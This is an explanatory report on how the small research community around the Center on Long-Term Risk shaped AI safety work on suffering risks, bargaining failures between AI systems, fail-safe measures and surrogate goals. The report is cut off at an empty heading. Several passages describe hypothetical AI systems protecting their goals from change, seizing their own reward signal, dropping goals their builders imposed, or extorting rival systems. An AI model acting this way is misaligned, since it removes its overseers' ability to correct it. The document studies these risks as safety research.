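# How the Community Focused on Worst-Case AI Outcomes Shaped AI Safety Research

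## Who the community is and what its ideas assume

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research charity in London whose staff study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause suffering on a vast scale. Together with a few allies who share its main aim, they number a few dozen people, referred to here as the worst-case community. Most researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, worry first about other things, such as humanity losing control of its machines or dying out. Some of the worst-case community's work has also appeared in university labs and at large AI companies, while other ideas have remained mostly within the group. This report is about how so few people came to affect what others in AI safety study, and where they failed to.

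### Suffering risks and existential risks

An s-risk (suffering risk) is the risk of an event that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. The wiki article *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, uses nearly these words. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor have moved to a relative standard in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), as last edited in 2019. They count suffering as large enough if it is significant compared with all the future suffering that people can expect to influence. The two standards give different answers if that total is enormous, because an event could then cause far more suffering than Earth has ever seen and still be small by comparison. The absolute standard is easier to work with.

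Existential risk is the older idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor object that this groups extinction with futures full of misery, which many people would consider far worse. They imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. They count this as an s-risk because 10²⁵ miserable lives is a vast amount of suffering, but not as an existential risk, because the future keeps nearly all its potential. A sudden extinction that left no sentient life behind would be an existential risk but not an s-risk, and a permanent dystopia would be both. The wiki instead classifies all s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition, which suits the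 dystopia but is a poor fit for the ten-billion-to-one case.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads part of the research at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), sorts s-risks by cause in CLR's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Incidental s-risks are by-products of some other goal, as when a civilisation runs detailed simulations whose inhabitants can suffer. Agential s-risks come from someone who means to do harm. Natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals, arise without an agent. The nearest precedent DiGiovanni offers is factory farming, which is incidental. The meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on and about 70 billion in 2020. Threats are agential, and Althaus and Gloor noted that a callous party can extort a compassionate one by threatening to cause suffering.

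### Does one have to think that only suffering matters?

Many in the community give suffering special weight, though they value other things too. Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) write in *About us* that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, but they also profess "commonsensical value pluralism". The argument for prioritizing s-risks does not require so strong a view about suffering. DiGiovanni breaks it into three premises: that people ought to try to influence the long-term future and can do so predictably; that reducing intense suffering is among the top priorities; and that the best way to reduce it is to prevent the worst plausible outcomes.

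Several moral views support the middle premise without treating suffering as the only thing that matters. One is that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Another is that everybody has a duty not to run foreseeable risks of terrible outcomes for others. People who are unsure which moral theory is right can also accept the premise, because the theories agree much more about extreme suffering than about what makes a future good. There is also a practical argument that requires no special moral view. Few people work on s-risks, so easy gains may still be available, and avoiding a class of disasters may take less control over the future than building a utopia.

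Althaus and Gloor express the disagreement with people who work on preventing extinction as an inequality. Let *r* be the number of units of happiness that a person thinks it takes to balance one unit of suffering. Preventing extinction looks good to that person only if the future's expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than *r*. The disagreement therefore depends on a moral number, *r*, and an empirical one, the expected ratio, and nobody can measure either. Althaus and Gloor grant that the ratio is above one, plausibly well above it, if one counts extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equal and opposite. Some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) had told them it was a million to one, which they thought far too high.

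One serious objection is that effects on the far future may be so unpredictable that nobody can tell which actions help. DiGiovanni suggests looking for near-term events that could lock the world into a lasting state, such as an AI system that wins out over its rivals and then protects its own goals from change. Another serious objection is that humanity should first survive and then reflect on what matters, which favours work on extinction. DiGiovanni replies that human values have often lost control in futures with s-risks too, so keeping options open does not favour extinction work in particular. The guide's concession that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction weakens the case more than either objection. For somebody who expects a wonderful future and weighs happiness and suffering equally, the case then rests on s-risks being neglected and easier to prevent. S-risks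 are clearly neglected, but the claim that they are easier to prevent is a guess.

In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Tobias Baumann uses "worst-case" for measures that make particularly bad outcomes less likely, and contrasts them with work on aligning AI with human values. The term has a different meaning in computer science, where a worst-case guarantee is a bound on an algorithm's behaviour that holds for every possible input. A measure against s-risks may offer no guarantee at all.

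### The organisations

| Name | Former names | Founded | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | Foundational Research Institute (FRI), until March 2020 | 2013 | Research on s-risks from AI, grants, training of researchers |
| Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) | GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland (predecessors) | by 2016 | Swiss parent charity of CLR until the end of 2021; ceased operations in 2025 |
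| Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) | none | 2020 | Think tank on s-risks and on ethics that gives priority to suffering |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Center for Emerging Risk Research; Polaris Ventures from July 2022 | 2019 | Swiss funder |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | none | 2021 | Grants for research on cooperation by and with AI systems |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) | none | 2022 | Research lab at Carnegie Mellon University |

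The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) started with volunteers and no budget, according to its *Transparency* page. The wiki entry *Center on Long-Term Risk* on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site, gives the date of its name change. Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering*, and Vinding left in 2026 to do independent research. Both organizations are tiny. CLR took on eight summer fellows in 2026, and its *Summer Update 2026* attributed slow progress on one of its two research streams to "very limited capacity." CRS had three members before it announced four new ones.

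Only CLR and CRS clearly belong to the worst-case community, in the sense that reducing s-risks is their main aim. Macroscopic Ventures is a borderline case. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists the organization's concerns as conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems, and Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* adds animals. The Cooperative AI Foundation and FOCAL are outside the community. The foundation's stated purpose is the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, and its trustees include senior scientists from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Vincent Conitzer, who leads FOCAL, was a well-known computer science professor at Duke University before the lab existed.

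CLR and FOCAL are closely connected, though. Macroscopic, under its first name, funded both, and the people involved overlap too. Jesse Clifton ran CLR until January 2025, now makes grants at Macroscopic, and sits on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board. When FOCAL takes up an idea from CLR, the idea has spread, but less far than if a lab with no such ties had taken it up.

### Chicken, threats and bargaining

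The group's work on conflict rests on a small amount of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One game, Chicken, covers most of it. Two drivers race straight at each other, and each can swerve or drive on. CLR's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), uses these payoffs for the game, with Driver A's payoff first.

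| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither driver gains by changing course alone. If A drives on and B swerves, A would drop from 1 to 0 by swerving, and B would drop from −1 to −10 by driving on, so neither changes course. The outcome where B drives on and A swerves is stable for the same reason. Both swerving is not stable, since either driver could gain a point by driving on. The crash is not stable either, since each driver would have done better by swerving.

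Crashes can still happen, because the game doesn't determine which of the two equilibria the drivers will reach. If each expects the other to yield, both drive on. In a third equilibrium, the drivers choose at random. If the other driver swerves with probability *q*, swerving has an average payoff of −(1 − *q*) and driving on has an average payoff of *q* − 10(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 0.9. Each driver therefore drives on one time in ten, they crash one time in a hundred, and each gets −0.1 on average, compared with 0 if both swerved.

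Now suppose A rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window where B can see. B has to choose between −1 and −10, so B swerves. A has made a credible commitment, meaning that A is bound to a future action and others have good reason to believe it. If B doesn't see the wheel thrown out, A has gained nothing and can no longer steer. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, both get −10. Since whoever commits first wins, each has a reason to hurry, and Clifton worries about AI systems or their overseers falling into such a "commitment race". Making the parties more transparent to each other could help, because each could spot the other's preparations in time to hold back, but it could also hurt, because a commitment is more worth making when everyone can see it.

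A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies, where carrying out the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the harm, so a rational threatener should back down, and a target who foresees this should refuse. On this reasoning, one-off threats never work. Clifton gives several reasons why they might work anyway. A threatener who expects to deal with others again may want a reputation for following through. It may have bound itself in advance, as driver A did. Or it may be spiteful in the way people are. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, even though they then get nothing. AI systems with humans in charge, or with humanlike habits from training, might do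 the same.

Carried-out threats and wars are both examples of bargaining failure, an outcome worse for every party than a deal they could have made. Clifton borrows an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, given here with illustrative numbers. Two countries want a territory worth 100 to each. One would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the stronger side and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the weaker. If they drew lots at the same odds instead, they would expect 60 and 40. But they would have to agree on the odds, and the loser would have to honour the draw. Real negotiations break down over both.

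Chicken and the territorial dispute are mixed-motive interactions, in which the parties share some interests and clash over others. Chess is pure conflict, while two people carrying a sofa downstairs have no conflict. Bargaining failures occur only in mixed-motive interactions, because the parties must have something to fight over and something they could both lose by fighting.

Applying this to AI takes further assumptions. Clifton expects that advanced systems may be able to bind themselves by changing their own code, build successors and model one another closely, and that the losses from failed bargaining may grow with the power of those involved. There must also be several powerful parties, since a single dominant system would have nobody to fight. Clifton grants that a single dominant system looks safer from conflict at first. The parties must also behave at least roughly like the rational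 players of the theory, and Clifton acknowledges that they may not. The research itself carries a risk, because a better understanding of commitment could make threats more effective. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the same warning about the skills it wants to promote.

### Why alignment does not settle the matter

Most work in AI safety concerns a different property, which Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, called intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021). His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) says that an AI is aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples because they mistakenly believe the operator likes them is aligned, even if the operator wanted oranges.

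Two AI systems with rival operators can therefore be intent-aligned, each trying to do what its own operator wants, and still crash in a game of Chicken. A misaligned system, meanwhile, might wreck human plans without creating much suffering. DiGiovanni accordingly holds that solving alignment looks neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. If a capable, aligned system has time to think before anyone commits to anything, it could plausibly work out how to avoid a crash without CLR's help, since no operator wants one. In a commitment race it may not have that time, and its operators may have already made the commitment for it.

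### What would count as influence

Claims that the group influenced somebody come in three grades: priority, acknowledgement and dependence.

Dated publications can establish priority, meaning that an idea came first, but web pages change. The essay by Althaus and Gloor contains the phrase "worst-case AI safety" and is dated 2016, but it was last edited in August 2019, so only an archived copy could show that the phrase was in the original. Priority is also weak evidence of influence, because people who read the same literature often have the same idea. It can even be missing where a group's own account suggests influence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions "concurrent and follow-up work by Anthropic" on inoculation prompting, a way of training language models on which CLR had led work. CLR may have influenced the follow-up work, but the concurrent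 work is poor evidence of influence.

Acknowledgement means that a later work names the idea as a source in its reference list, thanks or footnotes. In one of the clearest cases, Clifton credits Baumann with surrogate goals, a proposal for deflecting threats. Conitzer and Oesterheld, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, FOCAL's research agenda, cite Clifton's agenda alongside work by Allan Dafoe and others. The citation proves that they knew of Clifton's agenda, but not that it changed what they did. A passing "cf." is much weaker evidence of influence than a paper that adopts a definition or extends a theorem.

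Dependence means that the later work would not have happened without the earlier idea, or the money or people behind it. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks the right question about research it might fund: "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" Grant records and first-hand accounts from the people who did the work help answer that question but rarely settle it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* names the gifts that supported FOCAL at its start, which is good evidence that the lab owes its form to them, but much weaker evidence that Conitzer would otherwise have studied something else. Career records are limited in a similar way. In a fundraising appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) called its summer fellowship a springboard to other organisations, including the AI safety groups ARC and Redwood Research. Staff lists can confirm that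 a fellow moved, but only the fellow and their new colleagues could say whether the fellow would have got there anyway and whether they took any of CLR's ideas along.

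## From essays on suffering to a research programme on AI, 2009 to 2017

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which was called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) until 2020, grew out of a personal website. Brian Tomasik began posting essays on utilitarianism there in June 2006 and renamed the collection *Essays on Reducing Suffering* in 2008, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The oldest entry in CLR's *Research*, a dated list of 140 works, is Tomasik's 2009 essay on wild animals. Wild animals vastly outnumber the animals on factory farms, so Tomasik suggested that animal advocates pay more attention to suffering in nature. He thought humans might one day engineer kinder ecosystems, but spreading concern for wild animals among activists and academics seemed more effective for the time being.

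In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2023) extended this concern to outer space. CLR lists the essay under 2011, and 2023 is the date of its current version. Tomasik expected space colonisation to increase total suffering, but did not want to fight the many people who hope for it. Tomasik therefore recommended making sure that an intergalactic future is good if it happens, and leaving others to make sure it happens. Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risks".

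In July 2013 Tomasik ran a Facebook poll to name a new organisation for research on future suffering. Volunteers founded FRI that month, and Tomasik left a job at Microsoft in October to do research. FRI's first spending was $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

### Why animal advocates turned to AI

Much the same reasoning leads people to focus on both wild animals and AI. If the number of suffering beings is what counts, attention should go where most of them are or will be. That rule shifts attention from farms to nature, and then to a far future in which most minds may be digital.

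The size of the far future is no reason to work on it, though, if nobody can affect it. Laws get repealed, charities close and moral attitudes drift, so most attempts to shape events a thousand years away will probably fail. Advanced AI looked like an exception. A 2016 entry on CLR's list argues that AI systems smarter than humans would also be better than humans at preserving themselves and their goals. If such a system gained control of the future, its original goals could last as long as it did, and so could the influence of anyone who had helped to choose them. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* concludes that altruists should try to affect those goals and install precautions against likely failures.

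This argument assumes that AI systems would keep their goals stable in practice and that outsiders could push those goals in a predictable direction. Nobody could establish either assumption in 2016. If only the first is true, the future gets locked in and the altruists have no influence over it.

CLR's list has 57 entries from 2009 to 2017. The table sorts them by the area label CLR gives each. "Macrostrategy" means the study of which large-scale developments matter most.

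| Area | 2009–2015 | 2016–2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and meta-ethics | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Prioritization and macrostrategy | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| AI forecasting | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Multi-agent systems | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No label | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 27 | 30 | 57 |

Ethics fell from nearly half of the output to under a third. The labels don't show most of the work on AI, because CLR files much of it under prioritization. Of the 57 summaries on the list, 14 mention AI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people): 6 of the 27 up to 2015 and 8 of the 30 after that. This is an undercount, since Althaus and Gloor's essay discusses AI at length but its summary doesn't mention it. The tally also counts a short blog post the same as a journal article.

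FRI covered AI from its first year. The entries for 2013 include one on arms races between governments that build AI and one on whether the inner processes of a superintelligence could matter morally. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of mainstream attention to the field to 2014, when Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, so FRI took up the subject before it was fashionable. But FRI did not yet have a plan for what to do about AI.

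### Gloor's case for fail-safe AI

FRI had spent its early years asking whether AI safety as a whole helps or hinders efforts to reduce suffering. The question is hard because an AI under human control could also cause a great deal of suffering. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, proposed dividing the field up and looking for the parts that help most. The report's subtitle was originally "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention", but a later version softened it to "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures". The central idea came from Tomasik.

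Gloor starts with how many things must go right to reach a utopia. The right people must build the first superintelligence. They must know how to give it values and which values to give it, and they may need a correct theory of rational choice and protection against failures that are hard to foresee. Something will probably go wrong, and how much suffering follows depends on what goes wrong.

If an AI's builders keep control but have bad values, their AI might ignore nonhuman minds, punish an enemy group, or give every living human, including psychopaths, a galaxy to rule without restrictions. In what Gloor calls a near miss, the builders mean well but make a mistake, and their AI might fill the universe with humanlike beings in conditions that it wrongly counts as good for them. An uncontrolled AI has goals that nobody intended and that probably have nothing to do with sentient beings. It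 could still cause suffering as a by-product, through worker programs that feel pain, simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain minds, or wars with AI systems from other planets.

Uncontrolled systems could also differ in how much suffering they cause. The field's stock example, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would make fewer paperclips if it used computing power for simulations. An AI that only has to protect a single paperclip gives up almost nothing by running simulations, so it could run vast numbers of them to look for possible threats and might therefore cause more suffering. Gloor worried that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, could produce an AI with a similarly modest goal, because a system that has seized control of its own reward signal has little left to do except guard it. DeepMind had just had striking successes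 with the method, so Gloor considered safety work on it especially promising.

Gloor then argues that avoiding the worst outcomes takes less precision than achieving a utopia. Gloor adds that hardly anyone was working on the problem, and that people with almost any values could support such work or at least not object to it. One proposed measure is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, which takes over if the main goal fails a safety check. Another is a harmless dummy goal for early experiments, in case a test system unexpectedly becomes very powerful. Gloor warns that none of this work should speed up AI development.

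### How well the argument holds up

AI failures surely differ in how much suffering they would cause, but acting on this requires knowing which are worst. The paperclip example shows how little anyone knew about that. Gloor remarks in a footnote that an AI with a modest goal may be easier to bargain with, and might end up maximising something in return for favours from other systems. That would shrink the difference between it and a maximiser. The ranking also depends on whether worker programs can suffer at all, which Sotala and Gloor (2017) call a major question mark in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. If suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, then programs that suffer may be uncommon.

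The claim about precision is true in one sense, since anybody who reaches utopia has also avoided the worst outcomes. It doesn't follow that a year of work on the worst outcomes achieves more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that utopia has a 10 percent chance and the worst outcomes have a 1 percent chance. A year's work might raise the first figure to 11 percent or lower the second to 0.9 percent. Which is better depends on the stakes and on how far the work moves the odds, and the precision each goal requires determines neither. Somebody also has to install the fail-safe, which Gloor concedes would be harder in projects that take no safety precautions. Those projects are presumably the most likely to lose control.

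The claim that s-risks are neglected is the best-supported part of the case. Althaus and Gloor knew of no other organisation that made s-risks its main focus. But neglect is only a reason to look for easy gains, and FRI had not yet found any. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, a follow-up the list dates to 2017, describes the whole approach as "so far mostly theoretical".

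The most damaging objection is that solving alignment might remove most s-risks anyway. Sotala and Gloor put general alignment work first among their recommendations. They reason that hardly anyone wants vast suffering, so an AI with human values would prevent it. Fail-safe research must then be justified by the remaining cases, in which the AI's owners are cruel, aligned systems fight each other, or alignment almost works (a near miss). Near misses weaken the objection most, because progress that turns an uncontrolled AI into a nearly controlled one could make matters worse. If an AI maximises an explicit formula for human values, a single flipped sign would make it minimise them. However, nobody had shown that such cases were likely. Sotala and Gloor also point out a weakness in the best-known fail-safe, a backup goal. If that goal were to reduce suffering, rival AI systems could coerce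 the system by creating suffering.

### Taking the case to other altruists

Althaus and Gloor tell people who work to prevent extinction that this work is like buying lottery tickets for the future. A few tickets win a utopia, the better ones bring great happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, and the bad ones bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Althaus and Gloor advise people who care most about suffering to remove bad tickets from the draw and to cooperate with people working to prevent extinction.

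Althaus and Gloor reply to readers who find all this too speculative that many routes lead to vast suffering and only one has to come true. If ten independent scenarios each had a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 18 percent. But their scenarios are far from independent, because most require digital minds that can suffer. If such minds are impossible, all of those scenarios fail. Althaus and Gloor also admit that an indifferent AI could create happy minds by accident, but they argue that accidental misery is more likely than accidental value because the things people value are only a small part of what is possible. This is plausible for friendship or art, but less so for simple pleasure, which might arise by accident as easily as pain.

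Sotala and Gloor then published on the subject in *Informatica*, a peer-reviewed journal. They distinguish three kinds of outcome. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a fraction of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history combined, even if most people are happy. In a "net suffering outcome", mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a "pan-generational" one, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all the lives that will ever exist. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, might accept either of the first two if a much happier future required it, but not the last.

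The paper names three ways in which a superintelligence could cause such outcomes, and this part reprints material from Gloor's report:

- **Suffering subroutines** are worker programs that feel pain. Evolution arrived at pain as a way to guide behaviour, so pain may be the simplest solution for an AI as well. Joy might be missing, because on one psychological theory positive emotions lead individuals to build up skills and resources of their own, for which a controlling AI may have little use.
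- **Mind crime**, Bostrom's term, is the mistreatment of simulated minds, for instance in experiments on human psychology or as a means of blackmail.
- **Flawed realization** is the near miss again. An AI that learns its values from human history could pick up bad ones. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth objected that it might cause "lascivious" dreams, and they thought this worse than the pain.

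Other s-risks, such as economic competition that rewards anxious, overworked digital minds, or games full of sentient characters who exist to be hurt, could arise without a superintelligence. A superintelligence might even prevent these. The paper also reports Carl Shulman's counterargument that if civilisations one day mass-produce pleasure or pain as efficiently as possible, even a slight bias towards kindness would leave more pleasure than pain. This would make a future with more suffering than happiness less likely, but it would do little to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale.

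Sotala and Gloor conclude that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction. CLR's later beginner's guide is more cautious about the probability.

Max Daniel brought the term to a wider audience in June 2017, at an effective altruism conference in Boston. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) opens with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of a digital copy of a woman by making her live through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. He doesn't want to hurt her, only to make her obey. Daniel used the story to argue that s-risks don't require sadists. They could happen by accident, for example if the first sentient AI systems couldn't tell anyone they were suffering. Conflicts over resources could also cause them. Conflict later became the group's main subject.

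Daniel also rejected the argument that people should work on s-risks simply because they are the worst risks, since probability, tractability and neglect matter too. Daniel held that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction through AI, because they require only technology that people worried about AI were already considering. But most of Daniel's scenarios also require computers that can suffer, which extinction through AI does not. That extra condition must make s-risks less likely, though nobody knows by how much.

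### Early reception

FRI did get outside attention. In October 2016 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, interviewed Tomasik for an investigation into which beings deserve moral concern. In July 2017 Mike Johnson published a long critique of FRI's view that once you explain what a mind does, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. The criticism mattered for s-risks because any estimate of how much a program suffers depends on what suffering is. The philosopher Sander Beckers lists FRI beside OpenAI among the institutes that study long-term risks from AI, but cites Sotala and Gloor for harm that humans might do to AI systems, a minor theme of their paper. According to EA Forum's *S-risk*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours called s-risks a "potential highest priority area" in 2022.

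The most interesting response, if it was a response, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to work on AI alignment. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), he argues that the design of an advanced AI should be far from any design that could lead to a fate worse than death. An AI that maximises *V*, a complete formula for what humans value, is close to one that maximises −*V*, so a single error could turn one into the other. An AI that has *V* can also identify the worst outcome by human standards, which an extortionist could threaten to bring about.

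Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy *W* to the AI's goals, so that it maximises *V* + *W*. With *W* added, the worst outcome for the AI is something harmless, such as the existence of a sheet of paper with a certain string on it. A sign error would then lead the AI to fill the universe with paper, and extortionists would threaten to write the string. The decoy closely resembles a surrogate goal. Yudkowsky thinks this version would fail, because the AI would see that *W* was the only reason anyone would make the paper, and would leave *W* out of its successors. A better solution is to build an AI for limited tasks and never give it a full account of human values. If its trainers gave death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad", a flipped sign would not direct it to anything worse than death.

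This gives a clearer reason for Gloor's point about precision. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, but a fate worse than death is a narrow target that designers can stay well away from. But Yudkowsky's remedy works only if an AI must be able to identify terrible outcomes to bring them about. An AI with no idea of human values could still create Gloor's suffering worker programs as a by-product.

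Two readers raised other problems in the comments on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. One noted that an AI that can't tell death from fates worse than death would be indifferent if it had to choose between them, and would refuse a dying patient who begged to die. The other doubted that a system could learn what people value without also learning what they hate, since valuing freedom from pain means comparing it with being in pain.

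Yudkowsky's article is good evidence that a leading alignment researcher shared the concern, but weak evidence that FRI was the reason. It mentions neither FRI nor s-risks, and Althaus and Gloor note that Bostrom had already used the term "hyper-existential catastrophe". The only citation between the article and FRI's work is Sotala and Gloor's citation of the article. They had submitted their paper in August, and they cite the article as accessed on 11 December. Yudkowsky had last edited it on 5 December 2017.

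## Deflecting threats: from surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements, 2016 to 2026

In December 2017, the month of Yudkowsky's last edits, Tobias Baumann proposed an idea very similar to the decoy that Yudkowsky had considered and rejected. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving an AI system an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, in the hope that anyone who wants to threaten the system will threaten that goal instead. Baumann introduced the name "surrogate goals" and credited Caspar Oesterheld with the idea. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld had proposed it in unpublished work there in 2016, and Yudkowsky came up with a similar idea independently. The 2016 date comes from the group's own account, though Baumann's credit to Oesterheld supports it. Baumann's post was a runner-up for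 the AI alignment prize, so people outside the group noticed the idea early.

### How a surrogate goal works

Baumann's example is a woman who fears death threats and therefore makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Blackmailers can then threaten to make the sphere instead. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) use a more ordinary case in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice and Bob compete in a local market, and an AI agent built on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, makes some of Bob's decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the market. If Bob has taught the agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds the advertisements, she can threaten to burn $100 instead.

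Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the market would cost Bob $500 and earn Alice $500, and that the advertisements would do Bob $1,000 of damage. The agent refuses 30 percent of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat when it refuses.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's expected loss from giving in | 0.7 × $500 = $350 | $350 |
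| Bob's expected loss from carried-out threats | 0.3 × $1,000 = $300 | $0 |
| Bob's total expected loss | $650 | $350 |
| Alice's expected gain | 0.7 × $500 − 0.3 × $100 = $320 | $320 |

If *p* is the probability of refusal and *H* is the harm from a carried-out threat, Bob's expected harm falls by *p* × *H*. Alice loses nothing, because burning the money costs her as much as advertising and gets her what she wants equally often.

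This works only if the agent treats the two threats alike. If it reasoned that burning money hurts nobody and so refused half the time, Alice could expect only 0.5 × $500 − 0.5 × $100 = $200 from threatening to burn money, and she would go back to advertisements. Bob's agent therefore has to give in to threats that Bob himself would not take seriously.

If the agent treats both threats equally, Alice is indifferent between them and might still choose the advertisements. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) 2026 plan for this line of work, DiGiovanni suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper. If threatening to burn $99 sways the agent as much as threatening to spend $100 on advertisements, Alice's expected gain rises by 30 cents, which gives her a reason to prefer the harmless threat. Alternatively, the agent could give in to threats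 of advertisements slightly less often. That is riskier for Bob, because a rival who ignores the surrogate goal would be refused more often and do more real damage.

A surrogate goal does not stop extortion. Bob still loses $350 on average, and Alice still grows richer. Baumann knowingly accepted this because the obvious alternative, a vow never to give in, leaves threateners worse off. They might punish people for making such vows by harming things those people really care about. A goal that makes threats more attractive is also bad, since it invites more of them. Baumann therefore wanted surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", meaning that threateners gain exactly as much from threats as before.

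### Why Alice might not believe it

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent would mind. Once the agent has its new goal, Bob has an incentive to keep quiet about it, because telling people invites threats. Baumann suggested announcing the change before making it.

In 2018 Baumann described a harder version of the problem in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. People learn what others value mostly by watching what they do. Someone who goes to great lengths to stay alive, for example, evidently wants to live. But Bob doesn't want his agent to spend its time stopping strangers from burning banknotes, so a well-designed surrogate goal doesn't affect everyday behaviour, and others see no evidence of it. The agent could waste some money on the goal to prove its sincerity, but then the goal costs money. Baumann hoped that builders of advanced AI systems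 could make the systems' goals visible to everyone. If Alice thinks the surrogate goal is a ruse, she threatens to advertise, and Bob is no worse off than he was without the goal.

Private information can make a surrogate goal fail even when Alice believes everything. Suppose Alice can buy the advertisements for $60 through a friend, and Bob doesn't know this. She now expects $332 from threatening to advertise and $320 from threatening to burn $100, so she threatens to advertise. Bob could have the agent respond to a threat to burn just $50, which would raise her expected gain from that threat to $335, but this would make him a slightly better target for every rival. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem quantitatively. In the model, only the threatener knows how much carrying out each threat would harm them, for instance by damaging their reputation.

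A threatener who wants to raise the stakes might threaten the real goal and the surrogate goal together, so Baumann preferred surrogate goals without an upper limit, such as avoiding a sphere that is worse the larger it is. Complications also arise when several people care about the same thing. A death threat against Alice frightens her whole family, but if each relative has picked a different surrogate goal, no single harmless threat frightens them all.

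Like Sotala and Gloor, Baumann cites Yudkowsky's article. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI would drop the decoy from its goals at the first opportunity. Baumann answers that the AI could also care about keeping its modified goals, but concedes that it isn't clear how to build that in without blocking changes the AI ought to make.

### Commitment races

Surrogate goals make a failed negotiation less harmful but not less likely, and AI systems may still fall into the commitment races that Clifton worried about. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose ideas had inspired Baumann's thoughts on families and other groups, had written about such races in 2019.

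In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems compete for the same resource, and each can build a successor that will demand 60 percent of it and never settle for less. Because neither can quickly verify what the other has built, both lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same, and together they insist on 120 percent. Either system could add an escape clause, such as "60 percent, unless the other side has already made an incompatible demand". But a rival that can read it can make a high demand and wait for the clause to take effect, so each system may decide it is safer without one.

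The two systems could still agree in advance to make the clash harmless. For instance, they might simulate a war and honour the result. Neither side would have to lower its demand or accept anyone's idea of a fair split.

### The formal theory

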